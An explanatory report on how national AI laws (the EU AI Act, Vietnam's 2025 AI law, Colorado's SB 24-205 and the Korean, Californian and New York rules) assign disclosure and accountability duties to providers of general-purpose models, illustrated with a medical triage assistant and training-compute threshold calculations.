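# Disclosure and accountability duties for providers of general-purpose AI models in national AI laws

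## What is a general-purpose model, and who stands between it and the people it affects?

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many tasks, from drafting a contract to answering a question about chest pain, and that other companies can build into their products. Many researchers and lawyers call it a foundation model. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, train the most capable models. Thousands of other firms build on these models.

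Since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a growing number of lawmakers have placed duties on the companies that make these models. These include disclosure duties, which require companies to give out information about a model, and accountability duties, which require them to test it, reduce its risks and answer for what goes wrong. Many AI laws instead regulate a finished product in a particular use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on how companies produce a model and how many parties handle it before it reaches the people it affects.

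### How companies train, adapt and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect) whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. People rate its answers, or software checks its solutions to problems in mathematics and code, and the algorithm reinforces the better ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Building a leading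 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the finished model. The EU sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already crossed that threshold.

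Other firms then adapt the model. The lightest method is prompting, in which a firm writes instructions that accompany every question. Retrieval connects the model to a database and adds relevant documents to the question. Neither method changes the model's weights, but fine-tuning does, by training the model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. They also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards that the original developer trained into the model, and that the firm doing it may never notice.

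How much a firm can adapt depends on how the developer releases the model, and three forms matter most for the law.

When customers pay to use a model through an interface, usually an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers. A customer's software sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. The developer can monitor use, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the interface.

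With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it. A hospital, for example, could run it on its own machines without sending patient data outside. But the developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix, and users can remove safeguards much more easily than they could through an interface. Most developers who publish the weights keep the training data and code to themselves, so open-weight models are usually not fully open source.

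In the third form, the developer keeps the model inside the company for research or for its own staff. Outsiders know least about these models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and describes staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest models are fit for release. Such a model has no customers, but it can still matter a great deal to people outside the company.

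### A triage assistant and the names of its parts

A model on its own is of little use to a patient. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds components such as an interface, filters and access to records. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. EU lawmakers distinguished models from systems to provide legal certainty, as *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act explains, and the European Commission treats even an interface as a component of a system. By the same reasoning, an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, will usually be a system with a model inside it.

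Suppose a small firm builds a medical triage assistant that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to go to an emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. The firm cannot train a model itself, so it pays for access to one through a large company's API, writes instructions for it and connects it to a library of medical guidance. A clinic puts the assistant on its website, where a patient with chest pain uses it.

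| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | An AI model able to do many different tasks and to fit into many products | The large company's language model |
| AI system | A product or service that people use, which may contain a general-purpose model | The triage assistant |
| Model provider | The company that develops a general-purpose model and makes it available | The large company |
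| Downstream provider | A company that builds an AI system on a model made by someone else | The small firm |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work | The clinic |

These terms simplify the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, where "downstream provider" also covers a company that builds a system on its own model. American statutes instead use "developer", and "frontier developer" for the largest model providers. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, uses "deployer" for a company that adapts someone else's model, as the small firm does here. The patient has no title in the table. A person who uses a system privately is not a deployer under the EU definition and has no duties as one.

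Real chains can be longer or shorter than this. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) counts six kinds of participant, including the suppliers of data and of computing infrastructure. The chain is shorter when the patient asks ChatGPT directly, because one company is both model provider and system provider, with no firm or clinic in between. This is common, and *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Providers' terms tend to rule out clinical decisions, but according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* people increasingly make health decisions with these models anyway.

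### What each party knows, and what it can change

The model provider knows the most about the training data, but the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, observes that developers typically cannot know everything in datasets this large. The provider does know where it got the data, what it filtered out, which tests it ran before release, and which failures it found and accepted. It may not know that a clinic is using its model to sort patients.

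The small firm knows its own instructions, its medical library and any tests it ran itself. It knows only what the provider chooses or is obliged to pass on about the underlying model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what device makers may be unable to see: training, architecture, evaluation methods, limitations and updates. The EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* is meant to pass on such information, but it reserves the subject make-up of the training data, such as how far it covers healthcare, for the authorities, and it has no entry for test results. If the firm fine-tunes the model through the provider's service, knowledge is divided further, because the provider supplies the model and the computers while the firm supplies the specialised data.

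The firm can still test the assistant, but recent studies show that the results depend heavily on the test it chooses. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models conversations between nurses and patients a few turns at a time, as a real triage nurse would hear them. They scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. The models had done reasonably well on completed records. Hua and colleagues found a related fault in 11 models. When the right step was to ask the patient for more information, only about a third of the answers did so, even after an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

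Language models wrote most of the conversations in the first study and rewrote the cases used in the second, so neither study measures harm in a working clinic. A careful firm might also build a better assistant than a bare model with a short instruction. But a firm that tested its assistant only on completed records would have found little cause for concern.

Outside researchers found these faults with no inside knowledge of the training, which supports making the firm answer for its own product. The FDA takes this approach. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper leaves the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device. But a test result holds only for the version tested, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the model developer, not the device maker, may start a change to the underlying model.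 The firm's product could therefore change soon after passing every test. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also warns that vendors of commercial models may not disclose an exact version number or promise that a version will stay the same.

If the firm instead used a model with open weights, it would hold a fixed copy. Its tests would stay valid for that copy, and it could alter the weights as it liked. But the copy would have any flaws in the original, and a fix would reach the firm's patients only if the firm heard about it and installed it.

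Unlike either company, the clinic sees what happened to the patients afterwards. Its contract is with the firm, so it knows the assistant through the firm's instructions for use and knows hardly anything about the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this inability to see beyond one's contractual partners the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. The clinic can put a nurse in charge of checking the advice or switch the assistant off, but it cannot change the model.

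A patient who consults a chatbot knows the symptoms and sees the answer, but has no power except to ignore the advice. The way the answer is expressed gives little indication of whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 per cent of the chatbots' ratings of confidence in their own judgements were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot had classed as less urgent.

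*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the party at the end of such a chain may be unaware of a risk. A company further up the chain may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. That company may not know of it either. Or the risk may arise only when components are combined, as when a model that works well with full records is used with a patient who mentions the important symptom last. A duty to share information helps in the first case, but it helps in the other two only if someone also has a duty to look for risks.

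### Two kinds of duty, three audiences

A disclosure duty requires a provider to give information to a regulator, to downstream providers or to the public. An accountability duty requires it to assess and reduce risks, report incidents, submit to checks, or answer for harm. Smith and colleagues describe one rule of each kind. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of powerful models to report the results of any safety tests they had carried out, so a company that tested nothing could have complied by reporting nothing. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out tests. Incident reporting belongs with accountability, although it resembles disclosure, because a provider has to watch for failures before it can report them.

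Disclosure also differs by audience. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* names the three that the EU's Code of Practice serves: regulators, downstream providers and the public. A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence and compare providers, if its staff can understand what they receive. Downstream providers need enough information to build safely and meet their own legal duties. For the triage firm, that might mean known failures in medical use and a warning before the model changes. Published information reaches everyone else, including competitors, so it tends to contain the least detail. The clinic and the patient depend on what the provider publishes and what the firm tells them, because the Code does not treat them as a separate audience.

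Under an arrangement described in the FDA's paper, a model developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about its model, and a device maker could then refer to that file in its own application. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the practice for medicines, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to share how it makes the capsule. The regulator would then have information about the model that the triage firm might still lack.

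Duties of either kind can appear in texts with different legal force. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. An implementing decree is also binding. The government issues it under a power in the statute to fill in details such as thresholds and forms, and it cannot go beyond what the statute allows. Guidelines explain how a regulator reads the law and are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on those it has issued for general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes. A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that a company can use to show that it meets its legal duties. Signing the EU's code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

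## Why do laws built around deployment miss the model?

Model providers often fall within the scope of an AI law but have almost no duties under it. Many AI laws attach duties to specific uses, and a general-purpose model has no specific use until someone builds a product with it.

### How the gap arises

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, was deployment-based, meaning its duties depended on how an AI system was used. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the draft followed European product safety law and put most duties on the provider of the finished system, much as older laws put them on the manufacturer. The Commission proposed to ban a few uses of AI, set strict conditions for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and require only transparency for some others. It estimated that high-risk applications would make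 up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications.

This suits a product with a specific purpose. A company that makes lifts knows they will carry people, so it can work out what might go wrong, test for it and write instructions. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can do much the same.

Laws built around deployment assign a product to a risk class based on the use its maker states. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot state one, because a language model might draft contracts, write code or answer questions about chest pain, depending on what the buyer decides. The model therefore has no risk class, and its maker has no duty under these laws to assess risks, keep technical records or register anything. The use is settled only when another firm builds a product with the model, and the duties then fall on that firm and on the organisation that uses the product.

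Suppose a law built around deployment treats medical triage as high-risk. A small firm whose triage assistant runs on another company's model must show that the data behind the assistant are sound, that it has looked for foreseeable failures, and that the product still meets the standard after each change. The firm can test the assistant on sample cases, but much of the required evidence concerns the model's training data, known failures and updates. It can ask the model provider about these, but the provider has no duty to answer.

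If the law leaves triage off its list of high-risk uses, the strict duties apply to neither the model nor the assistant, and nobody is required to find the missing information. This is roughly what happens in Vietnam.

### Vietnam defines a developer, then gives it little to do

Vietnam's law is a useful test because it expressly mentions model builders. The National Assembly passed Law 134/2025 on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model, algorithm or AI system and directly controls the technical method, the training data or the model's parameters. OpenAI and DeepSeek fit that description. A "provider" puts an AI system into circulation or use under its own name, whoever built it.

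In the triage example, the large company is a developer, the small firm is a provider and the clinic is a deployer. *A Closer Look at Vietnam's New AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes the law as regulating "by role, not by industry". The main duties of each role are as follows.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Does it reach the company behind the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
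| 10 | Classify the system by risk, and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high | Provider | No |
| 11 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark or label certain AI-generated content | Provider and deployer | No |
| 12 | Detect and correct incidents, and report serious ones | Developer, provider, deployer and user | Yes |
| 13 | Have a high-risk system assessed before use | Mainly the provider | No |
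| 14 | Manage risks, data, records and human oversight for a high-risk system | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the deployer and user | No |
| 15 | Explain a medium- or low-risk system to the authorities when they have grounds to ask | Provider and deployer | No |

The large company would take on the provider's duties if it offered its own chatbot in Vietnam, because the chatbot is a system. It has none of those duties for the model it rents to the triage firm.

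Article 14 shows the difficulty most clearly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to govern its training, testing and operational data to ensure their quality "within technical capacity". A firm that rents a model has no technical capacity to govern the data used in pre-training. The qualification therefore excuses the firm, but no other article requires the company that trained the model to govern that data.

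Article 12 does apply to that company. It requires developers to help keep systems safe and, after a serious incident, to promptly correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. But the law defines an incident as an event during the operation of an AI system that causes or threatens significant harm. The company would have to act once someone informed it that the assistant had told a patient with a heart attack to stay at home. It would not have to warn the firm beforehand that the model handles such cases badly.

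The government filled in the details with Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026. According to Tilleke & Gibbins in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a preliminary report is due within 72 hours of an urgent incident and within five working days of any other serious one, with a follow-up within 15 days. The firm lists providers and deployers as subject to these deadlines, but not developers.

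Article 6 of the decree also makes clear that risk classification does not apply to AI models, except where a model is a component of a specific system (Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, in the newspaper Lao Dong). The exception changes little for the large company, because the system's provider still does the classifying. Article 15 likewise ties risk management to the system's purpose, scope of deployment and level of risk (Nam Dương, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*).

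Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must prepare a file describing the system's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, they need to disclose only what they lawfully have access to and control. This limit is fair to small firms, but it also allows a firm to comply fully while the ministry learns almost nothing about the model inside the product.

The law's later articles mention general-purpose models several times, but as things for the state to support. Article 16 commits the state to investing in them as public infrastructure, Article 18 gives priority to research on them, and Article 25 offers help to companies that develop foundation models. Three provisions could still affect a model provider. Article 7 forbids using data to train AI in breach of laws on personal data, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Article 28 requires "relevant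 organizations and individuals" to hand over technical files and training data during an inspection. Article 29 allows a deployer who has compensated a victim to seek reimbursement from the developer. The inspection power could be strong, but inspectors have to know what to look for and be able to reach a company that may have no office in the country.

### What this means for a triage firm in Vietnam

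The law describes high-risk systems broadly, as those capable of causing significant harm to life or health, which would seem to include a triage assistant. Under the decree, however, a system is high-risk only if it appears on a list issued by the Prime Minister. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* summarises the list of June 2026, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) gives 15 August as the date the list takes effect. Of the 46 systems, 31 concern transport and two concern healthcare. The two healthcare entries are AI-assisted surgical systems and surgical robots that can operate on patients or control treatment equipment.

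The triage assistant therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk class. It may count as medium-risk, a class for systems that can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. A patient typing into a clinic's website might well think a nurse was replying. If the assistant is medium-risk, the firm must notify the ministry of the classification and make sure patients know they are talking to a machine. The firm must also explain its safety measures if the ministry asks during an inspection or after signs of trouble, but nobody has to show in advance that the assistant recognises a heart attack.

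The Prime Minister can add to the list, and Article 6 of the law calls for stricter risk management in healthcare and leaves the details to the government and its ministries. Vietnam could therefore bring triage under stricter rules without regulating the model itself. It would then face the original problem of a small firm answering for training and testing that it did not do.

### The duties that Vietnam dropped

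Vietnam's drafters had seen this difficulty, and for some months in 2025 they planned to address it. The science ministry published a first draft in late September, about a month after the government requested it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, the draft's provisions on general-purpose models drew heavily on the EU's. All model providers would have had to keep technical documentation, respect intellectual property and reduce risks. Providers of models that posed systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, would also have had to test their models by attacking them, secure them against intruders and report incidents.

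A version of *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội [National Assembly], 2025) dated 10 October spelled out these duties. Article 20 required a model provider to assess its model's risks, publish basic information about its abilities and limits, and give the companies that used it the technical information, evaluation documents and tools they needed to comply with the law. Article 17 repeated the point for models inside high-risk systems. Providers of open-source models were exempt from the duties to assess, publish and share, unless the model posed systemic risks. The government was to set technical thresholds for models with systemic risks, and a national AI commission could designate others. The authorities could ban a model from the Vietnamese market if its provider broke the rules.

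In return, the draft was strict with downstream companies. Under Article 21, a firm could not escape or reduce its responsibility by pointing out that someone else had made the model. It could reuse the model provider's documents, but it had to verify them and answer for the finished system. The triage firm would have had a right to information and would have been responsible if it failed to use it.

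On 25 November, Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that a new draft cut the obligations for general-purpose models, along with requirements for foreign providers to register and to keep data in the country. The version the Assembly voted on two weeks later no longer had a separate section on models.

The reason for the changes is less clear than their sequence. Dinh's report presents them as relief for foreign companies, which would have borne most of the duties on models. People's Army Newspaper's *N.A. passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports a more general account from the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, who told the Assembly that the drafters meant to regulate inputs through data management, use through legal and ethical frameworks, and outcomes through accountability. These categories leave out the stage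 between inputs and use, when a company turns data into a model and tests it. Neither account fully explains the changes, though relief for foreign firms and a preference for regulating uses could both have played a part.

The cut took away local firms' right to information from their suppliers, which hurt small firms that wanted to know what they were building on. It also spared local firms some heavy duties, which helped small firms that wanted no paperwork. Article 21 of the Quốc hội draft would have made every organisation using a general-purpose model carry out duties corresponding to those of the model provider.

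### Colorado passes some information down the chain

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Its duties also depended on how a system was used, but it required more of developers than Vietnam's law does. As enacted, it required the developer of a high-risk system to summarize for deployers the kinds of data used in training, disclose the system's known limitations and explain how it had evaluated the system. A developer also had to tell the state's attorney general if it discovered that its system had caused discrimination.

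A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. A developer was a person who developed or substantially modified an AI system, a definition that fits the triage firm better than the company behind its model. The firm would then have to give documents to the clinic but would have no clear right to receive the same documents from its own supplier.

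The act's duty of care was also narrow, because it covered only unlawful discrimination. The act might apply if the assistant missed heart attacks more often in women than in men, but it would not apply if the assistant missed them equally often in everyone.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature failed to agree on how to amend the act and postponed it to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of where legislators drew the line than of how such duties work in practice.

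### How the EU came to regulate models

The EU also began with rules built around deployment, then moved away from that approach over about two and a half years. Its 2021 draft listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the providers of AI systems. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and expected the firms that used them to obtain whatever information they needed.

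The first changes came in the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. The Slovenian presidency of 2021 proposed to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly. In 2022 the French presidency instead added a section that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency kept this approach but left the details to later legislation, partly because the member states increasingly disagreed on the question. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

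The Council's version still focused on uses, and a model provider could easily avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use. Providers commonly rule out clinical decisions this way, so the company behind the triage assistant could have stayed outside the rules while patients kept asking its model about chest pain.

The European Parliament had been slower, which gave its members time to react to ChatGPT. Their position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have had to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks that remained. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.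 The list of risks was very broad, and a company cannot easily test a model for its effect on democracy. The Parliament had also placed these duties in a part of the Act about high-risk uses, where they fitted badly.

The strongest resistance came in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over and the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models as such. They argued that the risks lay in the applications and not in the technology. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, with no penalties at first. The three governments also wanted Europe to have its own model companies. The leading candidates were Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both had argued against strict rules for models.

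Under the compromise of 8 December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it and share information. Only providers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which spared most smaller developers the heavier duties. The compromise kept the codes of practice that the three governments wanted, as a way for providers to show compliance, but it made the duties themselves binding.

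*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that the EU has not abandoned its principle of regulating according to risk, as critics said, because some risks are by nature not confined to one use. This is a reasonable defence of the stricter tier, but it does less to explain why all general-purpose models need documentation while narrow models do not, a distinction the paper itself describes as puzzling. A firm that builds a high-risk system on a narrow model must still get information about the model by contract, even though narrow models can also have biased training data.

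### The case for regulating only uses

The three governments' argument is right for many harms. A wrong answer about chest pain is a nuisance in a quiz but may be fatal in a clinic, and the model provider cannot know how the triage firm has worded its instructions or whether a nurse checks the advice. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who can act. Deployers control who uses a system, for what task and with what human checks, so the duties over those things belong with them.

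Some duties belong with the model provider. Teichmann notes that a provider can foresee that people may use a language model to write malware or to make chemical weapons easier to design. Regulating uses does little to prevent this, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network will not comply with a rule to classify high-risk uses and notify a ministry. The criminal law can punish that person afterwards, but only someone with control over the model can make it less helpful to the next criminal.

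Some risks also arise before deployment. Thieves could steal a model's weights, or a company could use a powerful model internally before releasing it. A law that applies only once a product is deployed covers neither case. Even a law that mentions models may not cover them. The Quốc hội draft, for example, exempted development and testing that stayed entirely inside a company and affected nobody outside it.

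### Can contracts supply the missing information?

Supporters of use-only rules think the triage firm can find out about its model without a law. They expect firms to prefer model providers who supply the documents they need to sell their products, and they expect providers to compete to supply them.

Negotiating disclosure by contract can work when the buyer is important to the seller. A large hospital group or a government could insist on test results, notice of changes and a right to ask questions. A small firm usually accepts the provider's standard terms or goes to another provider, whose terms may be similar. Users of an open-weight model may simply download it under a licence, without any negotiation. A provider may also prefer not to put a known weakness in writing, because the document could help someone to sue. Competition does not remove that incentive, particularly if customers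 cannot tell which providers are withholding information.

A duty to share information corrects this with fairly little burden on the provider, which already has most of the information. But the duty has to cover what firms using the model need to know. A firm gains little from forty pages on a model's architecture if it receives nothing on the model's medical failures.

### One defect, many products

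A fault in a model can spread to every product built on it. Suppose a model tends to reassure people when it should ask another question. This fault might appear in a triage assistant, a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's helpline at the same time. Each firm would see a few odd answers and might blame its own instructions. A regulator that reviews each system separately could record three unrelated incidents unless it knew which model each product used. The model provider is in the best position to see the connection and, if it runs the model on its own computers, to correct the fault for everyone.

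When many firms build on the same model, they can end up repeating each other's tests. Suppose that 300 firms build health products on one model, and each spends 100 hours testing how well it handles drug names and doses. Together they spend 30,000 hours, much of it on the same questions. If the provider did the 100 hours of testing once and shared the results, and each firm then needed only 40 hours to check its own product, the total would be 12,100 hours. These figures are invented, but sharing results would save time wherever many firms need the same information.

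Those 40 hours remain because a provider's general test could easily miss a weakness like the one that Srirag and colleagues found in triage conversations, which completed medical records did not reveal. The firm can use shared results to decide where to look, but they don't prove that its assistant is safe, and a firm that treated them as proof might test less.

### Who gains from rules on models?

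Opponents of model-level duties also warn that such duties protect the companies already ahead. Compliance has fixed costs. A team of lawyers and testers is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but a serious one for a university or start-up with its own model. This objection is strong against duties that apply in full to every model, as those in the Parliament's June 2023 proposal largely did, but weaker against a short documentation duty for all and heavier duties for a few. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* adds that rules on models bind a small number of companies while helping the many that build on their work.

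Use-only rules can also favour large companies. A company that makes both the model and the medical assistant can answer a regulator's questions about training data internally, while a small firm that makes only the assistant has to ask a competitor. This advantage grows as the duties on finished products become stricter. In a country with no leading AI company of its own, the small firms are likely to be the local ones.

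## Which models and which companies should the duties reach?

Thousands of companies train or adapt AI models, but most of those models are small, narrow or little used, so a law has to specify which providers its duties cover. The European Union, South Korea and several American states all rely mainly on a training-compute threshold, but they set it at different levels and attach different conditions to it.

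### Thresholds from 10^23 to 10^26

The EU has two thresholds, and the lower one helps a company work out whether its model is general-purpose. The AI Act's test is whether a model can do many different tasks competently, which is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was 10^22. The Commission raised it because several of the smaller models it had used for comparison came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it thought those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

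This threshold is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below the threshold may still count if it can do a wide range of tasks.

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Above it, the EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The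 Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change either threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which contains the 10^25 presumption. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

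South Korea, California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Korea's decree covers a system only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses risks broad and serious enough to affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

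In the EU, designation is an alternative to the compute test, so the law can cover a capable model that took little compute to train. The Korean and American laws apply their other conditions in addition to the compute test, so those conditions can only narrow the laws' scope. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside those laws regardless of its capabilities or its developer's revenue.

### Working out where a model falls

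A developer can estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

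| Rule | Compute | Other conditions | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Above 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text; not confined to narrow tasks | Covered | Covered |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | Above 10^25 | Provider may contest; Commission may designate other models | Not covered unless designated | Covered |
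| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risks | Not covered | Not covered |
| California and New York: heaviest duties | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above 500 million dollars | Not covered | Not covered |

The smaller model would cross the EU's higher threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The larger one would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A developer can therefore move a model from one legal class to another by changing only the amount of training data. In the European Commission's examples, a model with only 600 million parameters passes 10^23 because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens does not.

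The approximation suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer would count only those. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this method to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at half their maximum speed, it gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumption, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in about eight months.

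Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually used slightly more than 10^25. This uncertainty matters only for models near a threshold, and the 405-billion-parameter model is far from one.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

A firm that fine-tunes a model changes what the original provider documented and tested. Someone should be answerable for the new version, but a rule that treated every such firm as a model provider would cover a very large number of firms. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

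The European Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model and about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model.

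Few firms will come near either figure. If the triage firm from the earlier sections fine-tuned the smaller model on 100 million tokens of medical conversations, it would use about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the original compute. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute, far more medical text than any small firm has. If it fine-tuned the model through the original provider's interface, the Commission might not treat the firm as the one modifying the model, because the provider would still control the weights.

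A firm that modifies a model enough to fall under the duties has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also takes on the duties for the most capable models.

If the firm does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission applies a stricter limit of a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A firm modifying the 70-billion-parameter model would face a limit about 60 times lower than if it knew the real figure. This could penalise a firm for its supplier's secrecy, although anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the compute.

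A firm can also become a model's provider without training it. If the original developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and another firm builds it into a product sold there, the Commission regards the second firm as the provider. This prevents a model from entering the European market with nobody responsible for it. But the new provider may know nothing about the training data, and would then be unable to document the model as required.

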